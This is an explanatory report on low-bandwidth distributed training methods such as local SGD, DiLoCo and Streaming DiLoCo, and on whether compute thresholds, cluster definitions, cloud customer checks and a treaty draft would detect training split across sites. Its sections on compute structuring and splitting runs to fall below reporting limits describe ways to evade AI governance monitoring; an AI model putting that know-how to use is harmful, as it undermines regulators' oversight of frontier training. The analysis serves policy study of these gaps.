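# Low-bandwidth distributed training and whether compute monitoring would miss it

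## Why frontier training is concentrated and why monitors rely on that

Compute monitoring means tracking advanced AI development through the computing hardware it needs. Some of it is already law, but much of it is only proposed. It relies on how companies train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They use very large numbers of specialised chips and have mostly kept them close together, in facilities that can use as much electricity as a city. A government that wants to know who is training such a model can therefore look for the buildings, the power supply and the chip orders.

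Newer training methods let groups of chips in different places train one model while exchanging far less data than older methods required, which weakens the reason for keeping the chips together. If these methods work well enough, a developer could train without a giant facility, and an inspector who looked only for giant facilities would miss the run. How likely that is depends on what data the chips have to exchange during training, and how often.

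### How many chips train one model

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start out random. The developer runs the model on a batch of text, measures how far off its predictions were, and computes the small change to each weight that would have improved the predictions. This list of changes is the gradient. The developer applies it and repeats the cycle with the next batch, hundreds of thousands of times for a large model.

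Training a frontier model on one chip would take too long to be useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training phase of one model, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A single chip would take about 300 years to do the same work. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in under two months.

The basic way to share the work is data parallelism. The developer makes identical copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each one a different part of the batch. Each replica computes a gradient from its part. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients, and each applies the average, so their weights are still identical when the next batch begins. No replica can start that batch until the average arrives, so the slowest link limits the speed of the whole run. Each gradient has one entry for every weight, so the amount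 of data a replica sends depends on the size of the model and not on how much text it has just processed.

Data parallelism accounts for only part of the traffic. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so each replica usually needs a cluster of chips. DeepSeek placed different layers of its model on different machines (pipeline parallelism) and spread specialised parts of each layer, called experts, over 64 chips in eight machines, so intermediate results had to cross between machines within every training step. The links between machines carried 50 gigabytes per second, but the traffic among experts still took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time.

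Distance adds a delay that extra network capacity can't remove. In Transformer's March 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that every connection delays data by a fixed amount of time, and that signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light. Longer routes have more connections and more fibre, so data takes longer to arrive.

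### A 671-billion-parameter model on a household connection

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) quantifies the problem for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The calculation assumes that the replicas exchange gradients over connections of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical consumer upload speed.

- For most of the run DeepSeek's batches held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 63 million tokens.
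- DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing by 63 million gives about 235,000 updates.
- A gradient with 671 billion entries at 32 bits each comes to about 21.5 trillion bits, or 2.7 terabytes.
- Each replica has to send its gradient and receive the combined one, which doubles the traffic to about 43 trillion bits per update.
- At 60 million bits per second, 43 trillion bits take about 716,000 seconds, or roughly 8 days.
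- At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 1.9 million days, or roughly 5,000 years.

The 5,000-year estimate includes only transfer time. It also assumes that each participant can hold the entire model, which no household computer could. It is a baseline for the simplest form of data parallelism, and nobody proposes to train that way.

DeepSeek's actual training run made 235,000 updates in 54 days, or one about every 20 seconds. Moving 43 trillion bits in that time would require a link of about 2.1 terabits per second, some 36,000 times the speed of the household connection. Epoch AI also calculates that if an exchange may take no more than ten minutes at 60 Mbps, the largest possible model has about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

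The whole calculation fits in one line:

transfer time = number of exchanges × 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

A developer may want to train one model at several sites, with chips that are well connected within each site but poorly connected between sites. The replicas of the model can exchange updates less often, as in DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). They can also send fewer numbers, or use fewer bits for each number. A company with enough money can keep its training method and pay for more bandwidth.

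### What concentration lets a monitor see

Frontier training is conspicuous for two reasons. It needs an enormous amount of computation, which takes many chips and a lot of power wherever the chips are located. The heavy traffic between chips has also led developers to put them in one place. Low-communication methods affect only the second reason, by reducing that traffic.

The largest of the resulting sites are easy to find. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre in late November 2026, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment and capacity equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

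Researchers can find such places without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff search satellite images for three things that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They can estimate the power used inside from the number and size of the fans. Diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and local governments often publish the applications. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff looked for freshly cleared land there and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

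The method is less reliable for smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the database focuses on newer and larger sites, but Epoch AI also acknowledges that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Satellite images also cannot establish who is using the chips, or whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

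*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for watching hardware. It argues that computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people, because of four properties.

Compute is detectable, for the reasons just given. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips, look up their specifications, and set limits based on both. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

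Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated, and increasingly so. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator would have few main owners to deal with but could still need them to report what their customers were doing.

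In a footnote to their section on detectability, Sastry and colleagues warn that training spread over many data centres might undermine it. They also name the need for a large data centre as one of three conditions that make compute governance more effective. The other two are that capable models take a lot of compute and that compute is expensive. Distributed training would affect the four properties unevenly. Chips would still come from the same few factories, and their holders could still withhold them, whether a site had 100,000 chips or 100. But smaller sites are harder to find. Measuring a training run, as opposed to counting chips, also gets harder, because an observer has to know that several smaller jobs belong together.

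### Distributed and decentralised training

People use "distributed" and "decentralised" almost interchangeably for training at more than one site, and the confusion matters for policy. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose using "distributed" when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, and "decentralised" when many parties contribute the chips and no single party owns them all. They classify models by the number of parties and sites involved. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several, and INTELLECT-1, a project led by the startup Prime Intellect, drew on many contributors in many locations. Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralised training also rules out any central coordinator. They say no project had fully achieved this by 2025, though some aim to.

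Large companies turn to distributed training because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts (MW), and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts (GW) or more by 2030. Decentralised projects want to use it to pool chips that no participant could afford alone, and to produce openly available models that compete with those of the big companies.

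Distributed training is well established. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres to work together, and *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the dedicated long-distance network that joins them. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager calls it "a network of sites supporting that one job." Splitting a run this way does little to hide it, because each site is still very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which concerns distributed training in this report's sense despite its title, sketches a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would average more than 800 MW, and in November 2026 only three data centres were known to be that large.

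Decentralised training is harder to regulate than distributed training, which has an owner who can answer questions and obey an order to stop. A fully decentralised run might have nobody who can do this.

### The worry, and what it assumes

Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 398*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter on AI research, that a lot of AI policy assumes the key to controlling AI development is to monitor large data centres and large amounts of cloud computing, and that distributed training breaks this assumption. He imagined a thousand AI systems, each growing on a thousand or more scattered computers that swap information "below the waterline of the monitoring systems", and he thought this would happen by default. He was responding to a new version of DiLoCo from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. The researchers had trained models of up to 4 billion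 parameters with it, and their figures for 100 billion came from simulation, so Clark was extrapolating a long way.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on computing power, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. They said only around a dozen companies owned enough data centres to train a frontier model, even counting all their locations together. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and linking the sites would require fibre construction, which is easy to track. The point about fibre holds only if the sites need their own, which is disputed.

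For monitoring to miss a frontier training run in the way Clark imagined, four premises have to be true together.

1. Developers can split training among sites with little loss. Replicas that exchange updates rarely, or in compressed form, drift apart between exchanges, and the merged model may be worse than one trained in a single place with the same amount of computation. A developer can make up a small loss by training for longer. A large one would defeat the purpose.
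2. The remaining traffic fits ordinary links, meaning connections that anyone can rent without laying cable. The baseline misses this by a factor in the tens of thousands.
3. Both of these hold at frontier scale. The message grows with the model, and a bigger run spread over small sites needs more of them, so success with a few billion parameters at a few sites is weak evidence about a frontier run.
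4. The chips and the sites can escape notice. Cheap communication is no help here, since somebody still has to buy the chips, power them and cool them.

In practice, projects have met some of the premises but not others. Microsoft has built infrastructure for frontier-scale training across multiple sites, but it relies on a private network and on campuses that are easy to find on satellite images. A group of volunteers uses small sites and ordinary household connections, but it has not yet shown that it can match the quality or reach the scale of centralized frontier training.

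## What monitoring rules measure: total computation, cluster size and connection speed

Whether a split training run escapes a rule depends first on what the rule measures. Some rules set a compute threshold, which applies once a model's training has used a set amount of computation. Others set a cluster threshold, which applies to a connected group of chips above a set capacity, even if nobody is training on it. A few recent proposals would limit what a finished model can do.

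Splitting training across several sites may remove a reporting duty that would have applied at a single site. Better drafting of the rules can fix this. Splitting may also leave the duty in place but make officials less likely to notice when a developer ignores it. Detecting such violations takes records, inspections or informants.

### Total computation

Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

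California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois also have frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, and finds that the draft largely keeps the states' definition of a frontier model as a foundation model (one adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

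Developers can estimate the total for a language model with a simple approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training, a third of the EU threshold. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of sites or the speed of the links between them. If a developer divides the tokens equally among ten sites, each site does a tenth of the work and the total stays the same. If the developer trains for longer to make up for quality lost by splitting the run, the extra training also counts toward the total.

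The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model by the same figure of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other substantial modification by the developer. SB 53 has a nearly identical clause. The bill's definitions do not mention data centres, clusters or network speeds, so a developer who trains in several places or stages has the same duties as one who trains in a single place.

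It is less certain what counts as one model. Copies that exchange updates throughout training are clearly parts of a single run, but if a developer trains several models independently and merges them at the end, it is less obvious that their computation should be counted together.

It can also be unclear who the developer is. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. Prime Intellect would qualify if a project like INTELLECT-1 passed the threshold, but a fully decentralised run might have no such entity. The bill also reserves its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor, for "large" frontier developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A company has to include its affiliates in these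 totals, so it could not avoid the tests by moving work to subsidiaries. But volunteers who pooled their chips could in principle pass 10^26 FLOP and still fall short of both amounts, so dividing a run among owners can change the legal duties even though dividing it among locations does not.

For a single company, splitting a run matters only for detection, which is already weak. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers to report their own computing figures. None has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Officials can at least compare the figures with the visible size of a giant site, but this would be harder with many small sites.

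### Connected groups of chips

A cluster threshold applies to hardware regardless of how its owner uses it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set thresholds for both training computation and clusters. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department then proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), with a revised definition of a cluster.

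The strictest definition comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and their paper includes a draft treaty to do this. The table gives link speeds in gigabits per second (Gbps).

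| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed US reporting rule | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbps | Over 300 Gbps | Over 25 Gbps in total between machines |
| Location | A single data centre | No condition | Co-located chips count together |
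| Joint work | No condition | No condition | Chips networked to work together count together |
| When chips count as one cluster | Location and link speed both apply | Link speed applies | Any one of location, link speed or joint work applies |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Never took effect | Researchers' proposal |

Secondary accounts sometimes confuse these provisions. Ansari, for example, describes the order's cluster reporting requirement as a duty of cloud providers, but it applied to anyone who held such a cluster.

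The two US capacity figures look alike, but the proposed rule is more exact because it addresses sparsity, a chip feature that skips over zeros and can double the speed a manufacturer advertises. If a rule doesn't say whether to count sparsity, estimates of a cluster's capacity can differ by a factor of two. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10^20 operations per second corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 15 times that capacity. A cluster exactly at the threshold could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training might reach 40% of the theoretical speed, in which case it would take about a month.

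Under the executive order, chips counted together only if they were in the same data centre. Hardware split between two data centres that were each below the limit would therefore not have been a reportable cluster, even with a very fast private cable between them.

The proposed rule dropped the single-data-centre condition. It covered machines "transitively connected" by fast networking, so if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. A broad reading would include campuses joined by a private long-distance network like Microsoft's. But the text still refers to "data center networking", and its definitions leave unclear whether a cable between two cities qualifies. Sites connected by slower links would have remained separate clusters under any reading.

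The speed limits fit older training methods much better than low-communication ones. The baseline for DeepSeek-V3, about 2.1 terabits per second, is far above every link speed in the table. A hundredfold cut, like the one Clark discussed in much smaller models, would reduce it to about 21 Gbps, which is below all three limits. Whether a rule can identify clusters by link speed alone therefore depends on whether such a cut would work for a model of that size.

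A developer who split a run would still have had to report the training to the US government, because both texts paired the cluster threshold with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. But the government would have lost the report on the hardware, which is easier to verify. An inspector can visit a cluster and count the chips, whereas an outsider cannot easily check a figure for total computation. The hardware report would also have given early notice, since the proposed rule would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters and training runs planned for the following six months. The Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

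President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as a note in the U.S. Code records, before the department had finalised the rule.

### The treaty draft's "work together" clause

The treaty draft of Scher and colleagues uses both kinds of threshold, at far lower levels. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the upper limit. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would be lawful only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

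The cluster limit is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. One unmonitored group of chips therefore poses little danger by itself, but many of them could train one model together.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the draft's original definition and explains the choice of 25 Gbps. The drafters wanted a figure high enough that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident, but low enough that nobody could connect unmonitored clusters and train a dangerous model. That speed is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. At the time, developers generally considered household connections too slow for training.

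The definition also counts chips as part of the same cluster if they "are networked to perform workloads together," regardless of connection speed or distance. Split training fits this description, so the chips at all the sites have to be in monitored facilities if together they exceed 16 H100-equivalents.

Joint work is harder to prove than co-location or network capacity. An inspector can establish co-location by looking around a room and network capacity by checking the equipment's specifications, but joint work depends on what the chips are doing with other chips somewhere else. If an inspector finds 16 H100s in an office, that installation is lawful on its own. To show that it belongs to a larger cluster, the inspector needs evidence from outside the room, such as network records, a witness, or the discovery of another site, and the owner can deny any connection. MIRI acknowledges this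 weakness in its draft, remarking that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", and has since added a memory limit to the definition.

The clause is still useful because, if a technician reports a network of hidden sites, the authorities can act without first arguing about whether the sites count as one cluster. Under the US executive order, the same testimony would not have shown that anyone had failed to report a cluster, because the order's definition would have treated the sites as separate.

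### Customer checks and compute structuring

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which could therefore notice large training runs. Proposals to have these companies monitor training usually borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers. Under these proposals, a cloud provider would verify the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, including a company's ultimate owners, and ask what the chips are for.

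Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign buyers who go through foreign resellers. It also called for rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model met that description if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the order's capacity and speed limits in a single data centre. Because both conditions had to be met, splitting a run of that size across several sites would have removed the reporting duty completely, whereas a threshold on total computation alone would still have covered it.

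Providers already record much of the information they would need for billing and fraud detection, including the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips are connected, and the power and bandwidth consumed. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, which would not require looking at the customer's data or code. An H100 at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which a provider can compare with the chip-hours it bills.

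The comparison fails if the customer uses more than one provider. Compute structuring means splitting a training run into parts that each fall below a reporting limit, much as some people split a large cash deposit to avoid a bank's report to the government. Suppose a law applies at 10^26 FLOP and a developer divides a run of that size equally among five providers. Each provider accurately records 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the limit, even though the whole run reaches it. Under a law like SB 53, the developer must still report the model, but no provider knows enough to notice if it doesn't.

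Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes splitting a run across providers much more feasible, since the parts no longer need fast connections to each other. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A provider could look for jobs that regularly exchange large amounts of data with the same outside addresses, but it would see only one end of the exchange. It would need information from the other providers to establish that the jobs belong to a single run. Kryś and colleagues also think developers could probably disguise the pattern of their traffic.

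Software that recognises training from the way chips behave has similar limits. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, classifiers used signals such as power draw and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to mislead them. Even a perfect classifier would only identify each job as training, without showing that the jobs were connected.

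Providers could close much of this gap by sharing customers' totals with each other or reporting them to a government office. This would not cover chips that a developer owns, or providers in countries that do not take part. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

The scale of frontier training gives providers some protection. Using 70 million chip-hours within 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and even a fifth of that is a contract for nearly 6,000. A provider is unlikely to overlook a customer that large, but it may have no reason to ask what else the customer is renting. Asking about purpose and ownership could therefore reveal more than keeping a running total.

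### The bills of late 2026

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, in its July text, measures total training computation and then sorts developers by revenue and spending. Hashim and colleagues call the later revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills.
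- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The duty arises at release.
- The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Its sponsors' announcement, published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives no compute figure.

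The duties in these proposals apply to models and the companies that develop them, so they are harder to avoid by splitting up a cluster than the old cluster definition was, at least legally. But they don't provide the advance notice that a hardware report would, unless the new regulator asks for it.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the official in charge would have to review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation. If that continues, a model below 10^26 FLOP may come to have the capabilities that worried the bill's drafters, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. This would matter most for decentralised projects, which have less computing power.

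SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cap the percentage of a very large developer's computing power that can be used for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Splitting a training run would not help a company comply, because the percentage covers all of its computing power. But to enforce the cap, the state would need to know how much computing power the company has across all locations and what each part is used for.

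### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). SB 27 could also lead to legal limits on the speed of capability gains, or on capability itself, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

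A compute threshold counts an hour of inefficient training the same as an hour of efficient training, so it can overstate what a poorly synchronised run has achieved. A test of the finished model measures the result, so it accounts for any quality lost because the sites communicated too little. It also covers a developer who reaches a dangerous capability with unusually little computation.

A capability test requires access to the model, which is easy to get when a developer publishes the weights or sells access, and impossible when officials do not know that the model exists. The test also has to wait until at least part of the training is done, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP for a run before it starts, and a regulator can require notice on that basis. A government that relied on capability limits would still need a way to find undeclared training, and would face the same difficulty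 when that training is spread across scattered sites.

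## Synchronising less often

In ordinary data parallelism, replicas exchange gradients after every batch. A simple way to cut the traffic between sites is to let each replica train alone for many steps between exchanges. The number of steps is called the synchronisation interval, H. At H = 500, sites exchange data one five-hundredth as often, but each replica spends nearly the whole run out of contact with the others, which may harm the model.

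### Local SGD

The basic form of this idea is local SGD (stochastic gradient descent). Each replica trains alone for H steps, computing a gradient from a batch of data and applying it at each step. The replicas then average their weights and continue from the average. If H is 1, this is the same as ordinary data parallelism. If the replicas average only once, at the end of training, it amounts to training separate models and merging them.

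Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that occasional averaging can work as well as constant averaging on strongly convex problems, where the error has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. K replicas make progress about K times as fast as one, provided that the interval H stays below a limit that grows with √(T/K), where T is the number of steps in the run. A longer run can therefore use longer intervals, but a run with four times as many replicas has to synchronise twice as often.

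The limit exists because the replicas train on different data and drift apart until the next exchange. Stich showed that the average squared distance between the replicas and their common average is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the step size and G is a bound on the size of the gradients. The possible drift therefore grows in proportion to H. The proof assumes a convex problem, so it does not cover neural networks such as language models, and researchers had to find by experiment how large H could be for them.

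### One round of DiLoCo

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted local SGD to language models. Their method uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning a gradient into a change in the weights. The inner optimiser trains each replica, and the outer optimiser combines the results.

1. All k replicas start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Replica i takes H training steps on its own share of the data and ends with weights θᵢ. The inner optimiser is AdamW, a common choice for language models, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
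3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, the total change in its weights since the round began: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k
5. The outer optimiser updates its momentum, v, a fading sum of the averages from all rounds so far: new v = 0.9 × old v + Δ
6. It then moves the shared weights: new θ = old θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new v)
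7. Every replica replaces its own weights with the new θ, and the next round begins.

This form of outer step is called Nesterov momentum, and the constants 0.9 and 0.7 worked most reliably in the original experiments. Like a gradient, a pseudo-gradient has one entry for every weight, so each message is as large as before and all of the saving comes from sending fewer messages.

Plain averaging, as in local SGD, is the special case with no momentum and an outer learning rate of 1 instead of 0.7. Suppose one weight starts the round at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average pseudo-gradient is 0.08, so plain averaging sets the weight to 0.92. In its first round, DiLoCo moves the weight further, to about 0.89. If the replicas make the same changes again in the second round, DiLoCo moves the weight by 0.15, nearly twice their average change. When the replicas move the weight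 in opposite directions, or reverse direction from one round to the next, the changes largely cancel.

In the 2023 experiments, plain averaging performed poorly and Nesterov momentum performed best. Douillard and colleagues could only guess why, but a later measurement suggests part of the reason. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles to each other. The average of eight such pseudo-gradients is only about 35% as long as each one (1 ÷ √8), so plain averaging loses most of the distance the replicas have covered. Momentum restores some of that distance in the directions that recur from round to round. The outer step also has a benefit unrelated to merging, since it improved the model even when applied every 500 steps to a single replica.

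### The 2023 experiment

The first DiLoCo models had 60 million, 150 million and 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the leading models of the time. In the main test, the researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model on web text in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then copied it to eight workers, which each trained for another 64,000 steps in 128 rounds of 500. The table compares the result with three other ways of continuing from the same starting point. Lower perplexity is better.

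| Method | Data and computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat ordinary data parallelism with one five-hundredth of the communication. But the last row shows that a single replica produced a better model by doing the same amount of computation in sequence. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that their method saves time but uses some extra data and computation.

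Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by 2.9%. Randomly discarding half of all updates, to imitate an unreliable network, increased perplexity by 2.1%. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Total traffic and peak bandwidth

For the 671-billion-parameter model, setting H = 500 reduces the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. Each exchange still takes about 8 days at 60 Mbps, so the transfers take about 11 years instead of 5,000. That is still far longer than the 54 days DeepSeek took to finish its run.

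The link speed needed depends on how long the chips may sit idle. At DeepSeek's pace of about one step every 20 seconds, 500 steps take about 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. A 4.3 Gbps link would take another 10,000 seconds to move the 43 trillion bits of one exchange. The replicas cannot start the next round until the exchange ends, so the chips would work only half the time. To keep them working 95% of the time, the exchange has to finish in about 530 seconds. That requires more than 80 Gbps, and the link would be unused while the chips work.

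DiLoCo therefore reduces total traffic by a factor of H without making each burst smaller. Peak bandwidth, the speed the link needs during a burst, falls only if the replicas can wait longer for the transfer. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for several models, including DeepSeek-V3. Its simulator makes different assumptions from the calculation above, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute figures.

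| Method, simulated for DeepSeek-V3 | Bandwidth to keep chips busy 50% of the time | Bandwidth to keep chips busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 324 Gbps | 687 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 4.3 Gbps | 72 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 1.7 Gbps | 28 Gbps |

All the DiLoCo figures are below the link speeds in the two US cluster definitions, while the figures for ordinary data parallelism are above them.

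### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Google method, which combines three changes to deal with the bursts. In this version of DiLoCo, the one that worried Jack Clark, replicas send the model in pieces, continue training while the data travels, and encode each number in 4 bits.

Each piece, or fragment, contains three of the model's layers. Every fragment still synchronises once every H steps, but the fragments take turns. If there are two fragments and H is 100, one synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic stays the same but is spread more evenly. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so each burst is one-eighth as large.

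A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for a fragment and keeps training while it waits for the average from all replicas, which arrives a few steps later. It then applies the outer step to the fragment's weights from the previous synchronisation and blends the result with the fragment's current weights, for example half and half. The chips stay busy, but the update is slightly out of date when the replica uses it. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend no more than five steps, because longer delays save little additional time.

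Sending fragments also seems to keep this process stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that, with the same kind of delay but no fragments, training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100 and about 500 steps with H = 30. An out-of-date update to a few layers appears to do much less damage than one to the whole model at once.

The complete method's test with the most training data used a 1-billion-parameter model, two replicas, H = 100 and up to 250 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism. The ordinary run exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the streaming run 11, about 400 times less. The longer interval accounts for a factor of 100, and the 4-bit numbers for the remaining factor of 4. Over a 1 Gbps link, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run less than 9. With unlimited bandwidth,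 either would take just under 7 hours.

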